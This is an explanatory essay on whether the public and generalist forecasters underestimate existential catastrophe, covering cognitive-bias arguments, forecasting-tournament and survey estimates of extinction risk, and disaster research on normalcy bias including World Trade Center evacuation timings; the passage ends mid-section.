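# Do outsiders underestimate catastrophe? Normalcy bias, optimism bias and scope neglect

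## What is the claim that outsiders underestimate catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. The few researchers who study these dangers tend to rate them as more likely than other careful judges do. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists on average put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years, put it at 1%.

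Sceptics attribute specialists' higher estimates of catastrophic risk partly to self-selection, since people who already fear for humanity's future are the most likely to make a career of studying it. Defenders of the specialists reply with the counter-bias argument, which holds that outsiders, meaning the general public and generalist forecasters, have biases that lower their estimates. Outsiders supposedly expect normal life to continue, think themselves lucky, discount what has never happened, and feel hardly more about a billion deaths than about a thousand. On this view, their low estimates are not a neutral baseline for judging whether specialists are alarmist. The argument's strength depends on how large these biases are and whether they affect estimates of probability at all.

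The idea is older than the tournament. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued that people are psychologically and politically disinclined to take very unlikely disasters seriously. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, pressed a difficulty that Posner had mentioned in a 2005 review of the book. Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other researchers had found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare, dreaded ones. Wiener nevertheless went on to develop the argument, describing the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks as a "tragedy of the uncommons" (Wiener 2016). In a lecture at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, he proposed that the public usually worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, but less than experts do about rare catastrophes. He attributed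 this neglect to a lack of examples that come to mind, numbness in the face of mass death, and weak deterrence.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists normalcy bias among the reasons most people dismiss existential risk without considering it. Normalcy bias is the tendency to mistake signs of disaster for ordinary life, and so to respond late or not at all.

### Yudkowsky's list of biases

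The psychology of judgement came into this subject largely through one book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). The chapter drew on "heuristics and biases" research, the study of the mental shortcuts people use and the repeatable errors that follow from them. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and his readers were people who assess global risks, few of whom had any training in psychology. He discussed the following biases, which do not all distort judgement in the same direction.

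| Bias | What it is | Likely effect on a judgement of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | Lowers estimates for events without precedent, raises them for events in the news |
| Hindsight bias | Seeing past events as more predictable than they were | Makes future surprises seem less likely |
| Conjunction fallacy | Finding a detailed story more likely than a bare one | Raises estimates for a vivid disaster, or for a vivid rescue |
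| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence for what one already believes | Entrenches high and low estimates alike |
| Anchoring and contamination | Starting from irrelevant information and adjusting too little | Either direction |
| Affect heuristic | Letting a general liking or dislike settle questions of risk | Lowers the perceived risk of technologies that people like |
| Scope neglect | Valuing the prevention of a harm with little regard to its size | Flattens the difference between large and enormous losses |
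| Overconfidence | Claiming more certainty than one's record warrants | Pushes estimates towards 0% or 100% |
| Bystander apathy | Acting less when other people are present | Reduces action |

Availability is the most natural bias to cite against outsiders, but it can lead people to overestimate risks as well as underestimate them. Yudkowsky's main example of underestimation is the flood plain, where residents and managers treat the floods they remember as the upper limit of how bad a flood can be. By analogy, he argues, people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. (Forrest Landry's later list of biases about extinction risk gives the same example under *Normalcy bias*, a term Yudkowsky does not use.) Yudkowsky also cites a 1978 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked people how often various causes of death occur. Their subjects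 greatly overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. In a follow-up study, the errors correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser conclude in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that availability can produce either excessive precaution or neglect, depending on whether examples come easily to mind. Extinction doesn't fit neatly into either case, because nobody remembers one but films supply plenty of images. Yudkowsky complains that fiction contaminates discussion of the subject.

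People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. This result is less famous than others in the chapter, but it gives a clearer reason to expect underestimates. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%, which is higher than most people guess. The same reasoning applies to extinction, because any one of several causes would be enough.

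None of these experiments was about extinction, however, and Yudkowsky said that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed yet. His chapter therefore offers hypotheses about how outsiders judge such risks, but very little direct evidence that they underestimate them.

Yudkowsky's paper also contains a warning that people who use it against outsiders tend to leave out: knowing about biases is dangerous to anyone who looks for them only in opponents. He cites experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The politically knowledgeable students were more prone to bias, apparently because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. Someone who learns the nine biases listed above can likewise use them to dismiss unwelcome claims. Yudkowsky avoided discussing research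 on overconfidence unless he had first given this warning. His remedy is to find an opponent's factual mistakes before discussing their psychology: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" By that rule, a specialist who thinks the superforecasters' 1% is too low has to show what they got wrong about pandemics or nuclear weapons, and a sceptic who thinks the specialists' 6% is too high has to show what the specialists got wrong.

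### Probability, badness and action

"Underestimating catastrophe" can mean underestimating how likely a catastrophe is, underestimating how bad it would be, or doing too little about it. A person can make one of these errors without making the others.

Suppose a dam above a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given year, and a failure would kill 5,000 people. One resident knows the probability but underestimates the harm. She pictures flooded cellars and perhaps ten deaths, which implies an average of 0.01 deaths a year, when the true figure is 5. Her neighbour knows both the probability and the death toll, but he wrongly votes against a cheap repair because nobody else in the street looks worried. Both would answer correctly if they were surveyed only about the probability of failure, so the survey would not detect either mistake.

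Posner's book has a real case of the same kind. To work out how much society should spend on preventing extinction, he valued each life at $50,000, on the premise that people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. The US government was using about $7 million per life to assess health regulations. The choice between those figures changes the value of prevention 140-fold while the probability stays where it was. (Posner chose the low figure to show that precautions were worthwhile even so, and he recognised that the public's disregard of unlikely risks might be a mistake.)

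At one point, Yudkowsky's chapter doesn't separate errors about probability, badness and action. He says people sometimes ask him why, if a given existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it, and he offers several possible answers. One is that people recall no past extinctions, which would lead them to judge the probability low. Another is that they prefer charitable gambles with a high chance of success and neglect the stakes, which concerns badness. A third is that they see everyone else calm and stay calm themselves, which is mostly about action. For this last answer he cites experiments in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room under a door. Of the subjects who were alone, 75% left to report it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two confederates of the experimenters who ignored the smoke.

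He also makes an observation, which he labels anecdotal, that people who would never hurt a child hear about human extinction and remark that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. Their error is not in estimating how likely extinction is.

This matters for the counter-bias argument because the specialists' critics dispute their probability estimates. Evidence that people respond weakly to large death tolls may explain why governments spend little on prevention, but it gives no reason to think that an estimate of 1% should have been 6%. Inaction is also poor evidence of a low estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might sensibly do nothing because she knows of nothing useful to do.

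### Looking for bias without knowing the truth

To call a probability too low, we need a standard to compare it with. This is usually the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. If a river has flooded a town twice in a century, the base rate is 2% a year. For human extinction, the count is zero, and it would be zero however dangerous the past had been, because otherwise nobody would be here to count. The problem is milder for lesser disasters, but past records can still mislead. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.4% a year. A hundred years of records would probably contain no such strike, so an analyst who relied on them would set the risk too low.

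The specialists' estimates can't serve as the standard either. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. Averaging many opinions removes errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that the whole group shares. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also told Rodriguez and Harris that the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates could both be too high or both too low.

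Waiting until 2100 will do little to settle which group was right, because extinction would leave no one to check the forecasts and survival would be only weak evidence. The specialists gave humanity a 94% chance of surviving to 2100 and the superforecasters gave it 99%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.05.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a deeper obstacle. People with different knowledge may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same one-off event, so no single value is correct for everyone. Probability theory only restricts how a person's answers may relate to one another. Researchers therefore test people's judgment by looking for answers that cannot all be right.

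Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran such a test on 245 students in April 1982. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake that would cause a flood with as many deaths, and their average was 3.1%. Floods from one cause can't be more likely than floods from all causes, so at least one average was wrong. Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. One group gave a 0.14% chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983, while another gave a 0.47% chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. We can't tell from these inconsistencies alone whether people overestimated or underestimated the risks. The students may have overestimated the chance of an earthquake flood because the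 story was vivid, or underestimated the chance of any flood when they weren't reminded of a way one could happen.

A second approach is to check people's record on similar events whose outcomes are known, but it is hard to decide which events count as similar. People overestimate rare causes of death. Yet when Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer to a factual question, the truth fell outside the range 42.6% of the time, which suggests that people badly underrate surprises. An advocate could choose either result as the model for extinction. On questions closer to the subject, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has so far found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, based on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by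 mid-2025. Karger had expected an unclear result, because participants who disagreed about long-run risk gave surprisingly similar short-run forecasts.

Researchers can also vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question, and see whether the answers change. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

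Such shifts are hard to compare in percentage points when probabilities are very small, because everything near zero looks alike. They are easier to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6, and a bias that halves a person's odds subtracts 0.7 from the log-odds wherever that person started. The specialists' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% are 1.8 apart on this scale. At least for the public, the format of the question can change estimates by much more than that. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage, a shift of roughly 14. The commenter wondered whether specialists and superforecasters would move in the same way. The answers alone don't show which format gives more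 accurate estimates.

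## How likely does the public think human extinction is?

When researchers ask for a percentage, most people give human extinction a fairly high probability, although the counter-bias argument assumes they give it a low one. During the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 members of the public. All were college graduates, and Bridget Williams reports that they were largely from the UK and the US. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 6% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, compared with 3% for the specialists and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

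On these figures, the public's estimates are much closer to the specialists' than to the superforecasters'. A habit that all non-specialists share therefore doesn't explain the superforecasters' low estimates.

### Estimates in percentages

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found much the same. They ran five online studies with 2,147 people, all but 143 of them in the US. In July 2022 they asked 185 Americans how likely extinction was in the next 100 years, and in March 2024 they asked another 251. The median answer was 5%. The researchers expected lower estimates in China, because collectivist societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more optimistic about the future. The median among the 143 Chinese participants was 15%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In all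 three samples, about three-quarters of people put the chance at 1% or more.

The means were 20% and 15% in the two American samples and 23% in the Chinese one, far above the medians, because a minority of people gave very high numbers. The average American's estimate can therefore differ fourfold depending on whether one uses the mean or the median, but neither is tiny.

Coleman and colleagues also mention an earlier survey in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. The two results are compatible, although the earlier one makes the public sound much calmer. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century doesn't expect it to happen by then, so she will name a later date if she has to name one.

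Estimates for AI alone can be higher still. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled American adults about a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elsey and Moss (2024) report in *British public perception of existential risks* that the median estimate in that poll for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, which a large cluster of people chose, and the other answers were spread across the scale.

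| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 912 graduates, largely UK and US | Extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | The same people | Extinction by 2100 from AI | 2% |
| Coleman and colleagues, July 2022 | 185 Americans | Extinction in the next 100 years | 5% |
| Coleman and colleagues, February 2023 | 143 Chinese | Extinction this century | 15% |
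| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | American adults | Extinction by 2100 from AI | about 15% |
| Coleman and colleagues, March 2024 | 251 Americans | Extinction in the next 100 years | 5% |

These answers are inconsistent. Americans gave a 15% chance of extinction from AI but only 5% from any cause, and the second figure should be at least as high because it includes AI. Growing alarm about AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 might explain a rise between 2022 and 2023, but could explain the 2024 figure only if the alarm had vanished by March. The surveys drew on different samples, which may account for some of the gap. It seems more likely that naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine and so raises the estimate.

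Another study by Coleman and colleagues suggests the same. In March 2023 they asked Americans about extinction "e.g., from nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced artificial intelligence, an engineered pandemic", and the median estimate among those who weren't trained first was 12%. Again, these were different people from those who said 5%, so the comparison is only suggestive. Coleman and colleagues recommend directly testing general against specific wordings.

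Very small probabilities are also awkward to express as percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies such as "1 in 10,000" for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1 in 100,000 chance would have to write 0.001%. If she prefers whole numbers, she must choose between 0%, which suggests extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is a thousand times her estimate. The cluster at 1% in Rethink Priorities' poll probably includes both people who meant 1% and people who meant "hardly any chance", with no way to distinguish them.

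Careless answers also push estimates up. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey and all of them think extinction is practically impossible, but 50 of them click at random on a scale from 0% to 100%. Those 50 will average about 50%, which raises the mean for the whole survey to about 2.5%. Random errors can't cancel out here because no one can answer below zero. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which reports on a survey of 300 Americans, acknowledges that not every participant took all the questions seriously and that some answers were obviously inconsistent. A few careless people affect the median much less than the mean, but using the median doesn't help if half the sample rounds up.

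### The same people, asked for odds

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its public sample again to test how much the form of the question affects the answers. This time it first showed people the probabilities of ten events, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction by 2100.

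The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. (Some later accounts give 1 in 30 million for all causes, but the tournament report and Karger both give it for AI.) People who had put the chance of extinction at 1 in 20 now put it 750,000 times lower. In log-odds, that drop is more than seven times the gap between the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates.

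The ratio of the median estimate for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed with the answer format. It was two-fifths when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. People seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how the risks compared, but almost no sense of how large any of them was.

Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* took the result as strong evidence that people had anchored on the numbers they were shown. That suspicion is reasonable, but the institute had changed several things at once. It used a new format, showed people a list of rare events, and asked them a question they had already answered. Being asked again with new information may itself have suggested to some people that their first answer was too high.

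The format could have had some effect even without a list. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less likely than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express a slight risk would therefore have to give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. One of the commenters had the same intuition, that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high. But it is hard to believe that this alone could move an estimate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million.

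The list of examples probably mattered more. Karger described a follow-up in which his team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. They were placing extinction at the bottom of whatever list they saw, so for them "1 in 10 million" can't have been a measurement of the risk. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret these people. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low.

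But examples can inform people as well as anchor them. Karger thinks most people don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few things in daily life are that rare. He demonstrated this by asking his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably deadlier and revised her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000.

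But she could use the lightning comparison only because she knew something about both lightning and allergies, and nobody has comparable knowledge about extinction. A person who hears that lightning kills 1 in 300,000 people still has little basis for deciding whether human extinction is more or less likely than that. So the bee-sting case shows that examples can help people with small probabilities, but not that they helped here.

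A better experiment would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. One commenter suggested showing some people rare events as percentages (0.0003% for death by lightning) and others ordinary events as odds (1 in 6 for a throw of a die, 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident). If the answers followed the examples rather than the format, anchoring on the examples would be the main cause. Until someone does this, the existing experiment shows that estimates are extremely unstable, but not why.

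It also leaves open which answer is better. People had more information when they answered 1 in 15 million than when they answered 5%, but there is a decent argument that the lower figure is too low. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, that asteroids have about a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. If he is right, the chance from all causes together must be far higher than 1 in 15 million, which is 15 times lower than the figure for asteroids alone. Asteroids are also among the smallest of the dangers that specialists worry about.

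Percentages also anchor people's answers, though, because they bring to mind election forecasts and chances of rain, which usually lie between 5% and 95%. A person looking for a low number in that range may choose one that is enormous for an extinction risk. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist and would err on the side of a lower risk. Her answer was about 15%, the same as the median in Rethink Priorities' poll. Many of the poll's respondents may also have meant their answers as low estimates.

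The same people gave both 5% and 1 in 15 million, so these figures are weak evidence for either side of the dispute over specialists. A sceptic can't quote the 1 in 15 million to show that the public thinks extinction negligible, and a defender of the specialists can't treat the 5% as independent support for their 6%.

### Polls that use words

Most opinion polls ask respondents to choose a phrase, such as "very likely", rather than give a probability. In a YouGov poll of Americans published in April 2023, 17% thought it very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. YouGov set no deadline, so respondents could have had the distant future in mind. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a similar question with a 50-year limit, and only 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely. The deadline may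 not explain the whole difference, since "moderately likely" and "somewhat likely" don't mean quite the same thing.

Answers like "somewhat likely" can't be reliably converted into probabilities. YouGov also found that 34% of respondents thought human extinction from any cause within 100 years was somewhat or very likely. If they took "somewhat likely" to mean a better than even chance, about a third of Americans were far more pessimistic than the median specialist. But someone who puts the chance at 5% could honestly give the same answer, taking it to mean "likely enough to be disturbing".

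"Concerned" is worse, because it needn't refer to probability at all. In the same YouGov poll, 18% were very concerned that AI might end the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might have been reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture. The more concerned of two people may even think extinction is less likely. For example, a mother who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 may be very concerned because her children would die, while her brother may put it at 20% and feel little because he has decided he can't do anything about it.

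Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. It estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. These answers don't suggest a frightened population, though headlines about the share of people "concerned" about extinction can give that impression.

Offering people a list of possible causes changes the result too. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated from the answers that 58% of Britons would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list to choose from in 2023, 17% chose AI. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone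 mentions it and then find the idea plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

Rethink Priorities had looked for this sort of embarrassment differently in its American poll, by asking people to guess what others believed. About 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, but the median guess at that share was 13% and the mean was 18%. Some people may have been hiding fears that they were willing to attribute to others, but Rethink Priorities acknowledges that they may also just have been bad at guessing what others think.

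Americans in the YouGov poll considered an asteroid impact a more likely cause of extinction than AI. In Britain, an estimated 25% would name asteroids, solar flares or other cosmic events unprompted, compared with 9% for AI. Ord estimates that the risk from asteroids is very small, and 80,000 Hours concluded that the public has a mix of more and less plausible fears. These fears fit poorly with the idea that the public dismisses everything unprecedented, although a person can rank asteroids third and still think they are very unlikely to cause extinction.

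This pessimism predates concern about AI. Reason's *The End of Doom* cites a 2012 Reuters poll covering more than 20 countries, in which 15% of people said the world would end in their lifetime. Respondents could have taken "the end of the world" to mean the Last Judgement as easily as human extinction, so the poll is little guide to their views on nuclear war or pandemics. But it does suggest that a sizeable minority will agree with an alarming prediction in almost any decade.

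Comparisons over time are risky for the same reason. In June 2026 a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, compared with 44% in YouGov's 2023 poll. The gap could equally reflect a steep fall in fear during three years of rapid progress in AI or a difference in wording, and we can't tell which without the same question in both years. The Argument's poll also found that only 6% named AI as a top issue, a result that is easier to interpret.

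### Belief and priority

If a quarter of people think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, one would expect more than 6% to call it a top issue. Coleman and colleagues studied the same mismatch in views about extinction in general.

They first asked their July 2022 sample whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 63% agreed. The median participant thought that the world spent 2% of its income on reducing the risk and that it should spend 11%. The 63% figure may overstate support, because people tend to agree with a worthy statement when they give up nothing by agreeing, and this one didn't mention anything that society would have to give up.

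In March 2024 the researchers asked people to rank extinction against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above better transport and fewer car crashes. The two surveys used different samples, but it's hard to see how an issue could be the very highest priority for most Americans in one and rank below law and order in the other, unless the first question made agreement too easy.

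Most people put the chance of human extinction at 1% or more, so Coleman and colleagues rejected the explanation that people think it too unlikely to bother with. Their participants instead set a very high bar for making prevention the top priority. The median American answer was that the chance of extinction this century would need to be 30%, and the median Chinese answer was 40%. In both countries, most participants' bar was higher than their own estimate of the risk (71% in the US and 64% in China).

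The researchers then tried to lower this threshold. In January 2023 they asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. Thinking about the city first made the larger disaster stand out, and the median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in that half, compared with 20% in the other. Yet when people chose between preventing extinction and spending on issues such as healthcare and education, the two halves answered almost identically. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 and 0.64, a difference that could easily have been chance.

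Another study, with 568 Americans, began with 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Participants learned, for instance, why preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption could be worthwhile if it might kill thousands. Afterwards they set about the same threshold as untrained people (20% against 22%) and gave extinction about the same priority (−0.69 against −0.68). But their median estimate of the chance of extinction was much lower, at 5% instead of 12%.

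Coleman and colleagues had not set out to lower anyone's estimate. Practice with numbers may have made people more careful, or the examples of unlikely disasters may have worked as anchors, as the list of rare events may have done in the institute's survey. A short lesson on a different topic more than halved the perceived risk of extinction but did not change the priority people gave it. If people set priorities by their probability estimates, they should have given extinction a lower priority. The training could also have raised its priority by teaching people to weigh the stakes, but the two effects would have had to be exactly the same size to cancel out, which is unlikely.

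Priorities also varied, with untrained participants leaning slightly towards preventing extinction in January 2023 (0.54) and slightly towards other issues in March (−0.68). The scale and list of issues were the same both times. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is much larger than the effect of either experiment.

People may have good reasons for their rankings that are unrelated to probability. Some may think that helping those who suffer now comes before protecting the future. Others may doubt that governments know what to do. In the first American sample, 92% said that humanity could act to reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction is a weak basis for a large budget. Most people think extinction would be bad, so indifference can't be the general explanation.

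### Can the public be said to underestimate?

The rankings offer a rough check on which of the public's numbers, if any, reflects what people believe. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction over 100 years means an average of 4 million expected deaths a year, counting only people alive today. We might expect someone who believed that to rank extinction near the top. A 1 in 15 million chance means about 530 expected deaths by 2100, or seven a year. Someone who believed that should rank extinction far below car crashes, which kill vastly more people, but Americans ranked it above them. Neither number matches the ranking. The simplest conclusion is that most people think extinction is possible and dreadful but have no settled probability in mind, and come up with a number when a researcher asks for one.

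The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists, superforecasters and the public the same question, in percentages, and the public's median was only 0.2 below the specialists' in log-odds. This counts against the claim that outsiders underestimate the risk. If the specialists are right, the typical member of the public is nearly right too, and biases such as optimism haven't lowered the public's answers much. The claim may be true of the roughly one in four Americans who answered below 1%, but not of the many who answered 10% or more.

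A defender of the specialists could reply that percentages inflate the public's answers more than the specialists'. Most specialists already have a view on these risks, whereas people who have never considered the question are more easily influenced by the response scale. One of the institute's employees said in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the format had probably affected tournament participants less than the public. If so, asking everyone for odds would put the public's estimates far below the specialists', and the first premise of the counter-bias argument would hold after all.

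That is a fair reply, and researchers could easily test it by giving specialists the coin, lightning and newborn-president examples. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet done so. More evidence about the public is coming from ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025 and combines nationally representative surveys with experiments on how to communicate catastrophic risks. Its researchers describe the existing literature as scanty. For now, the surveys provide much stronger evidence that people give extinction a low priority than that they give it a low probability.

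## Do people fail to recognise a disaster as it unfolds?

The idea of normalcy bias comes from research on how people behave once a fire or flood has begun, or a warning has just gone out, whereas surveys ask people about extinction while they are safe at home. To argue that this bias makes outsiders underestimate catastrophe, one has to show that people in a disaster, or just warned of one, mistake danger for ordinary life, and that the same habit lowers people's estimates of dangers decades away.

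*Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) summarised about three decades of disaster field studies, most by American sociologists. People usually explain the first physical signs of a disaster in everyday terms. They take a distant explosion for a backfiring truck, or an earthquake for passing traffic, and if a warning is vague they choose the most hopeful reading. Researchers called this the normalcy bias.

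One of the earliest works that researchers cite for normalcy bias is a 1982 conference paper by Okabe and Mikami about a false earthquake warning in Japan. Anyone who disbelieved that warning was right. It was probably the 1981 warning in Hiratsuka, an incident that Yoshii described in *Reactions of Residents to Earthquake Warning and Communication System* as a kind of social experiment.

### From the first sign to leaving

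Before evacuating, a person has to notice a sign or receive a warning and then work out what it means. Normalcy bias affects this interpretation. If the signs persist, she usually looks to other people for confirmation, which disaster researchers call "milling", before accepting that she is in danger. She then has to get ready to leave. Quarantelli reported that people at home usually put off leaving until the rest of the family has arrived or they know that everyone is safe elsewhere.

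People can be delayed at any of these steps, so leaving late doesn't show that they failed to recognise the danger. For example, a father may be quite sure that the river is about to flood but still wait for his daughter to come home from school. People don't usually freeze, either. Quarantelli found that passivity was very rare and that panic was also rare. The nearer people thought the danger was, the more they did about it.

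People may also react late because no warning has reached them. On 29 October 2024, floods around Valencia in Spain killed more than 220 people. The national weather agency had issued its highest level of warning that morning, but the regional government didn't send an alert to mobile phones until 8:11 p.m., when water had already swept through several towns. In Paiporta, one of the worst-hit towns, hardly any rain had fallen, so residents lacked even the most obvious sign of a flood. Some people died trying to move their cars out of underground garages. This looks more like normalcy bias, since they knew about the water but treated it as a threat to their cars rather than to themselves. The death toll doesn't distinguish them from people who never had a chance to react. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000), a review of research relevant to nuclear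 accidents, likewise found that whether people protect themselves depends on a warning's content and how it reaches them.

### The evacuation of the World Trade Center

Some of the most detailed timings come from the attacks of 11 September 2001. For a report published in 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, 440 from the north tower and 363 from the south. It chose them at random from a list of people with badges to enter the buildings. The table shows how many minutes survivors took to leave their floor after first becoming aware that something was wrong.

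| Where survivors were | A quarter had left by | Half had left by | Three-quarters had left by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North tower, up to floor 42 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5.7 |
| North tower, floors 43–76 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.8 |
| North tower, floors 77–91 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7.4 |
| South tower, up to floor 42 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6.3 |
| South tower, floors 43–76 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7.1 |

Most people therefore left quickly. A few took more than half an hour, which pulls up the averages.

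Before leaving, 70% of survivors in the north tower and 75% in the south talked to others. About half gathered their belongings, and about a third helped someone. Some behaved as though the day would go on as normal. One person in the north tower had seen documentaries about the building, felt safe in it, and went back to resend a fax. Another, above the 100th floor of the south tower, packed a bag expecting to go to the gym and then return to the office.

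NIST also asked survivors whether they had felt their lives were at risk. In the north tower, 41% had felt so at first and 52% by the time they were about to leave. Nearly half therefore left without fearing for their lives, so their leaving is weak evidence of how serious they thought the danger was.

It's hard to say whether they were wrong. About 7,500 people were below the 92nd floor of the north tower, and NIST estimated that 107 of them died, or roughly 1.4%. That is a frightening risk for a morning at work, but someone who knew the figure could still answer that she hadn't felt her life was at risk. The figure would also have been much higher if people had stayed.

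The south tower is harder to judge because for 16 minutes only the north tower had been hit. At 9:00 people in the south tower heard an announcement that their building was secure and that they could return to their offices. The second plane struck about three minutes later. By then, about three-quarters of the people who had been above the 78th floor had come down below the floors that the plane hit. Anyone who had gone back to a desk had followed official advice, so their return is poor evidence of a personal bias.

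These timings all come from survivors. This hardly affects the north tower figures, because nearly everyone below the impact escaped and nobody above the 91st floor could get out, however quickly they moved. But it greatly distorts the average for the upper part of the south tower, which was the shortest of all at 4.2 minutes because most people who lingered there died.

### Did people delay because they saw less danger?

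*Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers* (Kuligowski and Mileti, 2009) found that people who saw more signs of damage and thought the event more serious took longer to leave. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people stayed because they failed to see the danger. People who looked for more information or did more things before going also took longer. The paper applied path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how several factors affect one another and an outcome, to NIST's telephone interviews.

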